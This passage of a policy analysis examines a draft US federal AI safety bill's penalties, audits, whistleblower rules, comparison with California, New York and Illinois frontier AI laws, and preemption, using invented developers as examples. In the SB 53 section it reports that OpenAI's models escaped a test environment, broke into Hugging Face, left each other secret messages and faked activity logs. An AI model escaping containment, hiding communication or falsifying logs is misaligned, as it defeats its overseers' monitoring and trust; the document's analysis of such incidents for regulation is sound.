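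Readers disagree about how the fines would apply when a company breaks several rules at once. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the draft as capping the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, and suggests that the state laws, which have no such clear cap, might allow several fines for the same day. The sponsors' summary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, also describes fines of "up to $1M per day". Others think each violation would be fined separately, so two could cost up to $2 million a day.

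The wording suggests that fines for different violations would add up. The limit applies to each violation, and the sentence about days counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate one, but does not combine different violations into one. The sponsors could make this explicit by adopting the wording of the Clean Air Act, which sets fines "per day for each violation".

Even a daily cap might not cover the whole regime, because the audit section has its own penalty clause. Suppose Dogwood publishes no safety framework, hides a theft, and locks out its auditor. It could owe $3 million a day if the fines stack, or $2 million a day if each section has its own daily cap.

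A single violation that lasted a year would cost at most

365 × $1 million = $365 million.

That would ruin a small developer but barely affect a large one. Suppose Elm, another invented developer, has revenue of $50 billion a year, or roughly $137 million a day. The maximum daily fine for one violation would equal about ten minutes of its revenue.

One proposal would raise the limit to $1 million or 0.1% of annual revenue per day, whichever is greater. The table compares the two rules for a single year-long violation.

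| Developer | Annual revenue | Maximum under the draft, as a share of revenue | Maximum under the proposal, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (invented) | $200 million | 183% | 183% |
| A company just over the upper threshold | $500 million | 73% | 73% |
| Dogwood (invented) | $2 billion | 18% | 36.5% |
| Elm (invented) | $50 billion | 0.7% | 36.5% |

The proposal would change nothing for companies with less than $1 billion in revenue. For Elm, it would raise the maximum penalty from $1 million to $50 million a day.

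The argument for scaling the fine is that a leading lab could otherwise treat it as a cost of doing business. This argument is strongest for violations that are over before anyone sues, such as a report that arrived a month late, because $1 million a day is too little to worry a company of Elm's size. It is weaker for ongoing violations, because a court could also order the lab to comply, and defying that order would risk contempt penalties large enough to force it to obey.

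Scaling would make the maximum fine too high for minor violations. If Elm left the supported languages out of a report for 100 days, its maximum fine would be $5 billion. A judge would surely impose far less, but the draft lists no factors for the judge to consider, such as intent, harm, or how quickly the company fixed the mistake. If Congress raises the maximum, it should add such a list.

### What the audit fines leave out

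The audit section penalizes a large developer for failing to hire an auditor, give it access or keep the required records. It also penalizes a developer that does not send CAISI a written response within 30 days of each audit, or that leaves something important out of it. But the response need only describe what the developer has done or intends to do about the auditor's recommendations, so a developer could report that it has done nothing and plans to do nothing.

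The penalties also don't cover the extra audits that CAISI could order after an incident. If Dogwood refused one, the Attorney General could seek an injunction but apparently not a fine. This is probably an oversight, since an extra audit is the closest thing CAISI has to an investigation. Adding one letter to a list of subsections would fix it.

The referral clause should also be amended. Read literally, it lets auditors refer only violations of the audit section. If an auditor found that Dogwood had broken its own safety framework, which would violate section 111, the auditor would have no express power to refer the violation. CAISI could refer it after reading the audit report. Referrals are mandatory for imminent catastrophic risks, but the seven-day deadline is too long for risks that urgent.

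### When federal and state governments both sue

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this arrangement "cooperative federalism", meaning that the federal government sets one standard and the states help enforce it. The office argues that having several enforcers keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". If an Attorney General had no interest in AI safety, for example, California could still sue a developer.

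A state attorney general would normally have to send the U.S. Attorney General and CAISI a copy of the complaint before filing it. The U.S. Attorney General could then join the case, argue any point in it, and appeal. If the federal government sued first, no state could start a case against the same company over the same violations while the federal case was pending. If a state sued first and the federal government followed, the court would have to pause the overlapping parts of the state's case.

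The state's case would resume only if the federal one was dismissed without "a binding resolution on the merits". Suppose California sues Dogwood in March for hiding a theft, and the U.S. Attorney General files a similar suit in April and settles it in June for $500,000. If the settlement counts as a binding resolution, California's case is probably over. The federal government could protect a company by taking over a state's case and settling it cheaply.

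Trahan's office cites the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the Clean Air Act as models. COPPA, which limits the data that websites collect from children, is the closer match. Like the draft, it lets state attorneys general sue but bars them from starting a case while a federal one is pending. The draft would go further than COPPA by also freezing cases that states have already begun. Under the Clean Air Act, states write their own plans for meeting federal air standards and can usually set stricter limits on factories and power plants. The draft would give states no comparable role in setting the rules.

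A larger weakness is that states would opt in under regulations written by the Secretary of Commerce, and the draft sets no deadline for those regulations. Only a state that has opted in can sue under section 111. If the Secretary never issued the regulations, the states might never get their enforcement power, though their own laws on AI development would have been blocked since the day of enactment. The audit section has a separate opt-in that depends on rules from CAISI. Congress could remove this dependence on rulemaking by letting a state opt in with a letter.

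The draft also doesn't say what happens if California and New York sue over the same violation, or whether a state would keep any money it won. The second question might matter to states with small legal departments when they decide whether to sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What section 113 would protect

Government lawyers can act only on violations they know about, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. Section 113 would forbid employers from punishing people who report violations. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at almost any business. For example, it would protect a bank clerk who reported that a lending model was illegally rejecting women.

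Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else at the company with the authority to deal with misconduct. They would be protected even if they were mistaken, as long as they reasonably believed that what they saw was a violation. The draft would forbid punishments including dismissal, demotion, threats, harassment and blacklisting.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the Department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The draft uses the same burden of proof as a law that protects airline workers. The worker would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

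This matters because employers seldom admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the airline rule, a worker in such a dispute would not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a lie. But the rule would help only if the law protected the worker's original complaint.

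A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. An engineer on $400,000 a year who won after two years without work would receive $1.6 million in back pay before interest. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

The draft gives workers at least six years to sue in most cases, but they must go to the Department of Labor first. It appears to adopt the airline law's 90-day deadline for doing that, along with the rest of the procedure. An engineer who took four months to find a lawyer could therefore lose the right to sue years before the six-year period ended. The sponsors should write a longer deadline for going to the Department into the section.

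### Is that strong protection?

Sayidali and her co-authors credit the draft, "to an extent", with several good practices, including the reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal reports and the ban on forced arbitration. Section 113 would never expire, unlike the duties on developers.

Bullock considers the lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect. The section protects reports of violations of federal law, but he points out that state laws already do this, including in California, where most of the relevant employees live. He concludes that duplicating this protection adds little.

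The draft's whistleblower protections would not be entirely redundant with state law. A state can create a right to sue, but federal arbitration law generally prevents it from overriding a contract that sends the dispute to a private arbitrator. Congress can override such a contract, and section 113 would do so. The draft would also create new violations to report, because large developers would have to follow their own safety frameworks. An engineer could report a developer's failure to follow its framework as a breach of federal law. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues for protecting this kind of report.

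Bullock is right, though, on the main point that a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. Suppose Dogwood plans to test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. An engineer finds that the test environment has a route to the internet. Dogwood's framework contains no commitments about test environments, and no other federal law forbids the test. The engineer warns a manager, who ignores the warning. The engineer then writes to CAISI and is fired the next day. Section 113 would probably not protect the engineer unless they had reasonably, even if wrongly, believed that the test was illegal, which few engineers can judge without a lawyer.

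Staff at Birch, the invented lab with no revenue, would be less protected. They would have much less to report because the draft's duties for developers would not apply to Birch. After three years, the same would be true at every lab. Section 113's protection would remain, but it would cover less because breaking a safety framework would no longer violate federal law.

An odd phrase in section 113 complicates Bullock's objection. Besides reports of AI violations, the section protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law that covers federal employees. Those paragraphs protect warnings about a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. The engineer's lawyer could argue that the phrase extends the same protection to employees of private companies, because it would otherwise have very little effect.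 Dogwood's lawyer would answer that those paragraphs protect only government workers.

The sponsors do not seem to have intended the broad reading, since their summary mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has signalled that it might be willing to fix the gap, which suggests that it agrees there is one. The text should be clear enough that employees don't have to risk their careers on how a cross-reference is interpreted.

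### The Grassley bill

Bullock considers the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) the gold standard. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill with five senators from both parties. Its procedure and remedies are almost identical to those in section 113, but it protects reports about more things, including a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Under this bill, the engineer who warned about the leaky test environment would have a good case.

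Obernolte himself sponsors the House version, according to DLA Piper's list of bills incorporated into the draft. The draft omits the clause about dangers. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

Under the wider protection, the danger has to be specific as well as substantial, so a general fear of superintelligence would probably not qualify. This standard has protected federal workers for decades, and courts have experience with it. Both points address the reasonable worry that "danger" is vague and that companies would face claims from every employee who disagreed with a release. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, regards protection for warnings about such dangers as the Grassley bill's most important feature.

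In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the Senate text, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the bill's wording on failing to respond appropriately, because a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. If Dogwood had added a flimsy firewall after the engineer's warning, it could claim to have responded. They recommend protecting the report of a danger regardless of what the company did about it, as the law for federal employees does.

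Several of their other criticisms apply equally to section 113:

- AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, and courts have not settled whether a worker who wins can recover shares that had not yet vested.
- Outside evaluators who test a lab's models may have no protection from the lab, because it does not employ them.
- An employer could threaten a foreign researcher's visa, which neither text mentions.
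- Neither text fines a company for retaliating. The only cost is what it must pay the worker.

On the last point, Gitau and colleagues suggest a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For Elm, which has $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $500 million, a far stronger deterrent than the engineer's $1.6 million.

Neither text would protect someone who went to the press. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Section 113 would stop such a contract from taking away his right to report a violation to Congress, but it would not protect a public warning, which is what he wanted to give.

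Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public warnings when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This limit is sensible because a public warning could reveal a weakness to attackers. Adding the danger clause is more urgent. The sponsors could copy it from Obernolte's own bill, but they left whistleblower protection out of the FRONTIER Act altogether.

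## How do the duties compare with the laws of California, New York and Illinois?

Three states have already passed safety laws for frontier developers, and the draft's sponsors copied a good deal from them. Bullock writes that some of section 111 is "lifted almost verbatim" from California's law, which New York and Illinois had also followed closely. In early December 2026, only California's law was in force, and the other two were due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

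### The three laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 follows their report, and an official analysis for the California Assembly calls its approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires and earthquakes.

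New York's legislature approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after agreeing with legislators on significant changes, to be made through a later amendment, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The amendment became law on March 27, 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex (2026). It replaced the original article with one much closer to SB 53. Copies of the 2025 version, which has different definitions, still circulate online, so readers may need to check which version they have. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the current official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

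Illinois acted last, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, a month after the draft came out. Capitol News Illinois reported his complaint that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass something similar. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that no other state had required independent audits of frontier developers. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Illinois also forbids its cities to regulate frontier models.

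Virginia's SB 384 only directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study a possible system of independent verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. California went further in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813, a separate law that creates a framework for outside assessments of AI safety (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*).

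### The laws side by side

The New York column below follows the amended text from the New York State Senate, and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | The draft | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations and over $50 million in revenue; large developers, over $500 million | 10^26 operations and no revenue floor; large developers, over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
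| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same amounts, but from a single incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Framework | Large developers, within a year of enactment | Large developers, since 2026 | Large developers, from 2027, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers; only large ones must summarize risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California, with machine-readable summaries |
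| Reportable incidents | Unauthorized access to weights, failed safeguards, or loss of control | Unauthorized access to weights or loss of control, if it causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
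| Outside audits | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | None | None | Every year from 2028, with no licensing |
| Ownership filings | None | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Almost any worker who reports a violation of federal AI law | Safety staff who report a violation or a catastrophic danger | None | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for each day | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | Same as New York |
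| Enforcer | U.S. Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Power to make rules | Commerce Department and CAISI | Narrow | Broad, held by an office in the Department of Financial Services | No general power |

### Smaller developers and the size of the fines

The state laws have no revenue floor, so Birch, the invented lab with no sales, would have to report incidents in all three states but would have no duties under the draft.

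The states' wider coverage matters less than it first appears, because their main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If Birch or Cedar hid a reportable incident, New York's attorney general could not seek the $1 million fine. The draft would not penalize Birch either, but Cedar, a mid-sized company with $200 million in revenue, could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

New York also has a better way to protect universities than a revenue floor, even though protecting them is one of the best arguments for a floor. The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. Congress could copy that exemption and drop the floor, which would exempt universities but still cover Birch.

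For large companies, the draft's penalties seem heavier than New York's or Illinois's when a violation lasts more than a few days, because the draft counts each day separately and neither state has a clause that does. If Dogwood published its framework 100 days late, New York could apparently seek $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one, while the draft would allow $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft may be less stringent than the states for large companies, since New York and Illinois can seek $3 million for a repeat violation. On this reading, however, a state fine for a single violation would be higher only if the violation was a repeat and lasted no more than two days.

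The states have the better rule on false statements, however. They forbid any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes it, and they don't require proof that the developer knew it was false. The draft bans only statements in transparency reports that the developer knew were inaccurate. It also exempts statements made in good faith, which adds little because the ban already covers only deliberate falsehoods. The exemption comes from the state laws, where it protects a company that makes an honest mistake, and the sponsors kept it after narrowing the ban.

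### Incidents and deadlines

All three states use practically the same list of critical safety incidents. Three of the four items require that harm has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

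New York and Illinois set a short deadline for reporting a narrow set of events, most of which would already be in the news. The draft allows more time but covers a much wider set of events. The wider coverage matters more than the shorter deadline, because a report of a stolen model after two weeks is much better than no report.

The reporting periods also start at different points. Illinois counts its 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's text includes that starting point and a second one, the developer's own "determination" that there was an incident. A developer that was slow to report would presumably argue that the later one applies. New York's new office could settle which one applies with a rule.

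Each of the three states can approve a federal standard for incident reports and treat a developer that meets it as having met the state's own reporting requirement. New York would still get a copy of each report. Illinois would accept compliance with an approved federal law in place of its whole Act, but only if that law also required independent audits.

Reporting under the draft might not qualify as a substitute for reporting under any of the three state laws, because a federal standard has to be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The draft's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is not equivalent to the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California also allows 15 days, but its law has a separate trigger for deception that the draft lacks. With small changes to the draft, a company could report an incident once, to CAISI, without Congress displacing any state law.

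### A stolen model

Fir, another invented developer, had $600 million in revenue last year, so it is a large frontier developer under the draft and all three state laws. At noon on March 1, 2027, its security team confirms that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt so far.

On May 10, the thief uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. Fir learns at noon that day that its stolen model was responsible. This comparison assumes that the draft had become law, that its reporting channel was open, and that it had left the state laws in place.

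| | After the theft on March 1 | After the injury on May 10 |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by May 25 |
| New York | No report | Report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services by noon on May 13 |
| Illinois | No report | Report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general by noon on May 13 |
| The draft | Report to CAISI by March 16 | Fir may amend its earlier report |

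If the thief was still attacking hospitals, Fir would also have only until noon on May 11 to make an urgent report. The draft would require Fir to report to a law enforcement agency, while the state laws would let it report to a public safety agency instead.

Under the draft, the government would have had 55 days' warning. If Fir had reported nothing during those 55 days, it could have owed up to $55 million under the draft but nothing under any state's incident-reporting rules.

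The gap could be even wider in practice, because in this example Fir finds out what the thief did. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which software the attacker used. If nobody connects the injury to the stolen model, Fir never has enough information to trigger the state duty. The duty may also not apply if the thief used the model to steal $900 million without hurting anyone, because the loss would fall below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk.

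Fir's own framework might fill part of the gap. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and New York will too, so a company whose framework promised to report every theft to the authorities would have to do so. But each company chooses whether to make that promise, and one that expected to be embarrassed could leave it out.

### Audits and ownership filings

Under the Illinois law, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

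An auditor under the Illinois law, unlike an assessor under the draft, doesn't have to judge whether a company's framework is adequate. A company with a vague framework could therefore get a clean report every year.

But the public would see more of an Illinois audit. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, whereas the draft would send audit reports to CAISI and exempt them from public-records requests. Publication also puts the auditor's reputation at stake, which is useful because Illinois has no auditor licences to revoke. The draft's sponsors could require publication too without weakening its other provisions.

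New York and Illinois will also require a disclosure statement, which the draft does not. A large developer will not be allowed to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless its statement is current. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only those who own at least half, and most have no such owner. The difference makes some sense because federal securities law already requires people who acquire more than 5% of a public company to identify themselves.

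These filings could show, for example, that a foreign government's investment fund owns a tenth of an AI lab. They would also create the first official lists of large frontier developers, because both states must publish the names of those that file. The fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That would matter little to a company with $500 million in revenue, though it might care more about openly breaking the law in New York.

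Both states will charge large developers for the cost of running these laws, so their new offices should have some funding regardless of the state budget. The draft lets CAISI's director decide whether to charge developers in much the same way.

### What has SB 53 achieved so far?

California has almost a year of experience with its law. Large developers have published frameworks, although some lack detail. But the law has so far failed to make companies report the kind of incident its supporters worried about.

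The first public dispute came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI disputed this and said its safety report for the model had clarified ambiguous language in its framework. Whoever was right, companies that write their own frameworks can reinterpret unclear language in them later. New York's requirement that frameworks go into detail might leave less room for this, as might the minimum standards that Commerce could set under the draft.

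A bigger test of the law came when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, which the law also did not cover, according to Mission Local.

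Snow's conclusion is debatable. Most of the triggers clearly don't apply because nobody was injured, but the one for deception might. Mission Local reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like using deception to defeat the developer's monitoring. SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations designed to produce such behaviour, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, and nothing suggests it wanted the agents to falsify their logs. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk. LawAI considers the same question under all three state laws and calls the answer "far from clear".

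The draft would have required OpenAI to report the loss of control whether or not it involved deception. This is the best evidence that the draft's broader triggers make a practical difference.

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This fits the Hugging Face break-in, but the proposal would not cover the theft of Fir's weights or a model that sabotaged only its own developer.

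California officials have started to respond. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the break-in. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom ordered new safety rules on September 18 that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed. Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

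Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies are complying with California's SB 53. According to CalMatters (2025), Californians can't obtain incident reports through records requests, so they can't tell whether a company has ever filed one. The state's annual reports start on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves the attorney general to rely on news stories, tips and suspicion.

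Whistleblower tips may also be scarce, because SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who found a dangerous flaw would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does protect the employees it covers when they warn of a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law, which section 113 of the draft does not clearly do.

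In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. They want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Judged by that purpose, SB 53 has been disappointing so far, because the state learned about the most informative incident of the year from OpenAI's announcement.

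### Does the draft add anything to state law?

Some commentators argue, with some justification, that the draft would do little to reduce risk because the states already have similar requirements. Every leading American lab does business in California, New York and Illinois, so each would have to publish a framework and transparency reports with or without the draft. A company that already complies with SB 53 could probably meet most of section 111 with minor changes to the documents it already publishes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach and mentions further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

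But the claim is too strong even judging by the text alone. No state requires a report when someone steals a model and nobody gets hurt, requires an outsider to judge whether a company's safety plan is adequate, or licenses the auditors. The draft adds all three, which is a substantial change, though it also omits several state requirements, such as regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

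Bullock adds that similar wording can have more effect in a federal law than in a state one. Part of his argument is that CAISI could set minimum requirements for an audit and update them when they became outdated. This is convincing as a comparison with Illinois, which requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", because frontier AI has few such standards and SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write them.

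It is weaker against New York. The RAISE Act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each listed task, and the state can fine a large developer whose document does not comply. The new office can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. As the law is written, New York could do much of what Bullock hopes Commerce would do about xAI's vague framework.

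Bullock may be too pessimistic about New York's financial regulator. In 2017 it issued detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, and the Federal Trade Commission later drew on them for one of its own rules. But the regulator already licensed those companies and its staff knew them well, whereas it has no such history with AI labs.

Bullock also argues that the federal government should build expertise before a crisis, because only it could handle one, for both constitutional and practical reasons. He credits the writer Anton Leicht with a similar point. If they are right, the draft's most valuable result might be an office whose staff had spent three years reading incident reports and arguing with auditors. In an emergency, they would know whom to call at each lab and which test results to distrust.

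Congress could build an expert office without passing the rest of the draft, by giving CAISI $100 million a year and letting it test models with the companies' consent. That would help, and it would be easier to pass. But an agency that only advises gets little practice at writing rules that survive in court or dealing with companies that refuse to cooperate, and it would need those skills most if voluntary arrangements broke down. The need to build expertise is therefore a good reason to give CAISI some real duties, although it doesn't settle how many.

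How much the draft would add to the state laws depends largely on whether the Commerce Department would use its powers. Bullock is unsure, since Secretary Howard Lutnick had not publicly softened his scepticism about AI safety even after Mythos. If the department wrote no rules and CAISI licensed no auditors, the audits could not begin, no state could opt in to enforcement, and companies could publish frameworks as vague as they liked. Critics who say the draft adds little would then be nearly right, because its main addition would be a broader duty to report incidents, which only the U.S. Attorney General could enforce.

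There is some evidence that the Commerce Department can change course quickly. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, a more drastic step than anything in the draft. The alarmed officials who did so might also have written safety rules if they had had the power. But writing audit standards takes months of work, and a department that acts only when alarmed may never do it.

The draft's expiry date weakens Bullock's fallback argument that even a badly run programme would leave useful powers in the statute for officials who later wanted them. If Congress had passed the draft in December 2026, the powers would have lapsed in December 2029. The next president takes office on January 20, 2029, so a new Secretary of Commerce would have had less than eleven months to use them. A deadline for the first rules would be a better safeguard than hoping for a more willing Secretary,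 because outsiders could sue the department if it missed the deadline.

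## What would the states give up in exchange, and was the exchange judged fair?

In return for the federal duties, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models, but they could still regulate how companies sell and use them. This was the most unpopular part of the draft. People who had read the text closely disagreed about how many state laws it would displace.

### What section 121 would bar

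Section 121 would bar state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. Obernolte and Trahan define development to include everything up to the decision to release the model, so a state could not, for example, require a company to test a hiring model for racial bias before launch, or set the score the model would have to reach.

States could still enforce laws of general applicability, which do not single out AI. An employer that rejects people for being over 50 breaks the same discrimination law whether a manager or a model picks the candidates. States could also regulate anything that happens "upon or after" a model's deployment, including how businesses offer or use products that contain one. Their attorneys general could use the enforcement powers the draft gives them.

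Section 121 also preserves remedies under the common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case, such as those on negligence. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, an Ohio jury could find that the developer had trained it carelessly and award the family millions of dollars. But the Ohio legislature could not pass a law specifying what careful training involves, so developers would still face such lawsuits without a statute that sets out how to avoid them.

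Bullock calls the exception for post-deployment activity "somewhat opaque". It is unclear, for example, whether the exception covers a state law on fine-tuning when a clinic downloads a published model and fine-tunes it on transcripts of therapy sessions. Section 121 treats the clinic as the developer of a new model, so the law would regulate development. But the clinic is also acting after the original model was deployed, so the exception seems to protect the law. The exception should probably take precedence, because it begins "Nothing in this section preempts". However, the sponsors can hardly have meant to leave all fine-tuning of published models to the states.

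### Any model, however small

The federal duties would apply to perhaps a dozen frontier developers, while the bar on state laws would protect every company that trains a model. The draft's definition of an AI model has no minimum size, so it covers both the models behind chatbots and a bank's credit-scoring formula with ten weights fitted to old loan records.

Ginkgo, another invented company, earns $5 million a year from a small model that scores people who apply to rent apartments. The frontier duties would not apply to it. A state could still enforce its housing discrimination law and regulate landlords who use the scores. But it could not require Ginkgo to check the model for racial bias before selling it, and the draft contains no federal rule requiring that check.

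The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan objects that California's law on training data has no size threshold, so startups have to comply along with the biggest labs. That is a reasonable argument for sparing a small developer like Ginkgo some paperwork, but the states would give up a power over Ginkgo and get nothing in return.

For the largest developers too, the bar on state rules would cover more than the federal duties do. Their main duties concern catastrophic risk, but the bar would also block state rules on how they handle bias, privacy or children's safety during training, where the draft imposes no duties of its own.

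### Which state laws would go?

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, because the draft imposes similar duties. The office lists two other California laws as preempted. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The office expects the draft to preempt only part of SB 942 but doesn't specify which part.

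The draft would not replace either law with a binding federal rule. Developers would not have to mention training data in their transparency reports, and the government's watermark standards would be voluntary.

As Roll Call noticed, the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Either way, the state could not enforce its law. California might still argue that parts of SB 53 survive, since a company has to publish its transparency report by the time it releases a model, which is arguably an activity "upon" deployment. The sponsors could prevent this argument by naming the laws they want to displace.

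Some secondary reports get these laws wrong. Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) names AB 1008 instead of SB 942. AB 1008 is a privacy law about personal information in AI systems, and Trahan's office does not mention it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) suggests the draft would leave Illinois's SB 315 in place, which contradicts the office's list.

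Bullock thinks the bar would reach far beyond the frontier safety laws. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, replied in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that the bar is "extremely narrow".

| Disputed law | What it covers | Bullock | Chilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas's TRAIGA | Among other things, developing AI systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct, or developing them in order to produce child abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly barred | Survives |
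| Colorado's SB 189 | Automated tools that help make important decisions about people | Almost certainly barred | Mostly survives |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | Among other things, using personal information to train such tools | Some almost certainly barred | Some probably barred |
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Chatbot services open to the public | Could go either way | Survives |

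### How would a court read "specifically regulating"?

According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles what it means. He considers it narrower than "relating to" and broader than "expressly", two terms familiar to courts. Statutes that displace state laws "relating to" a subject reach almost anything connected with it. The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on junk email, displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. He takes that to mean only laws that name the subject in their text.

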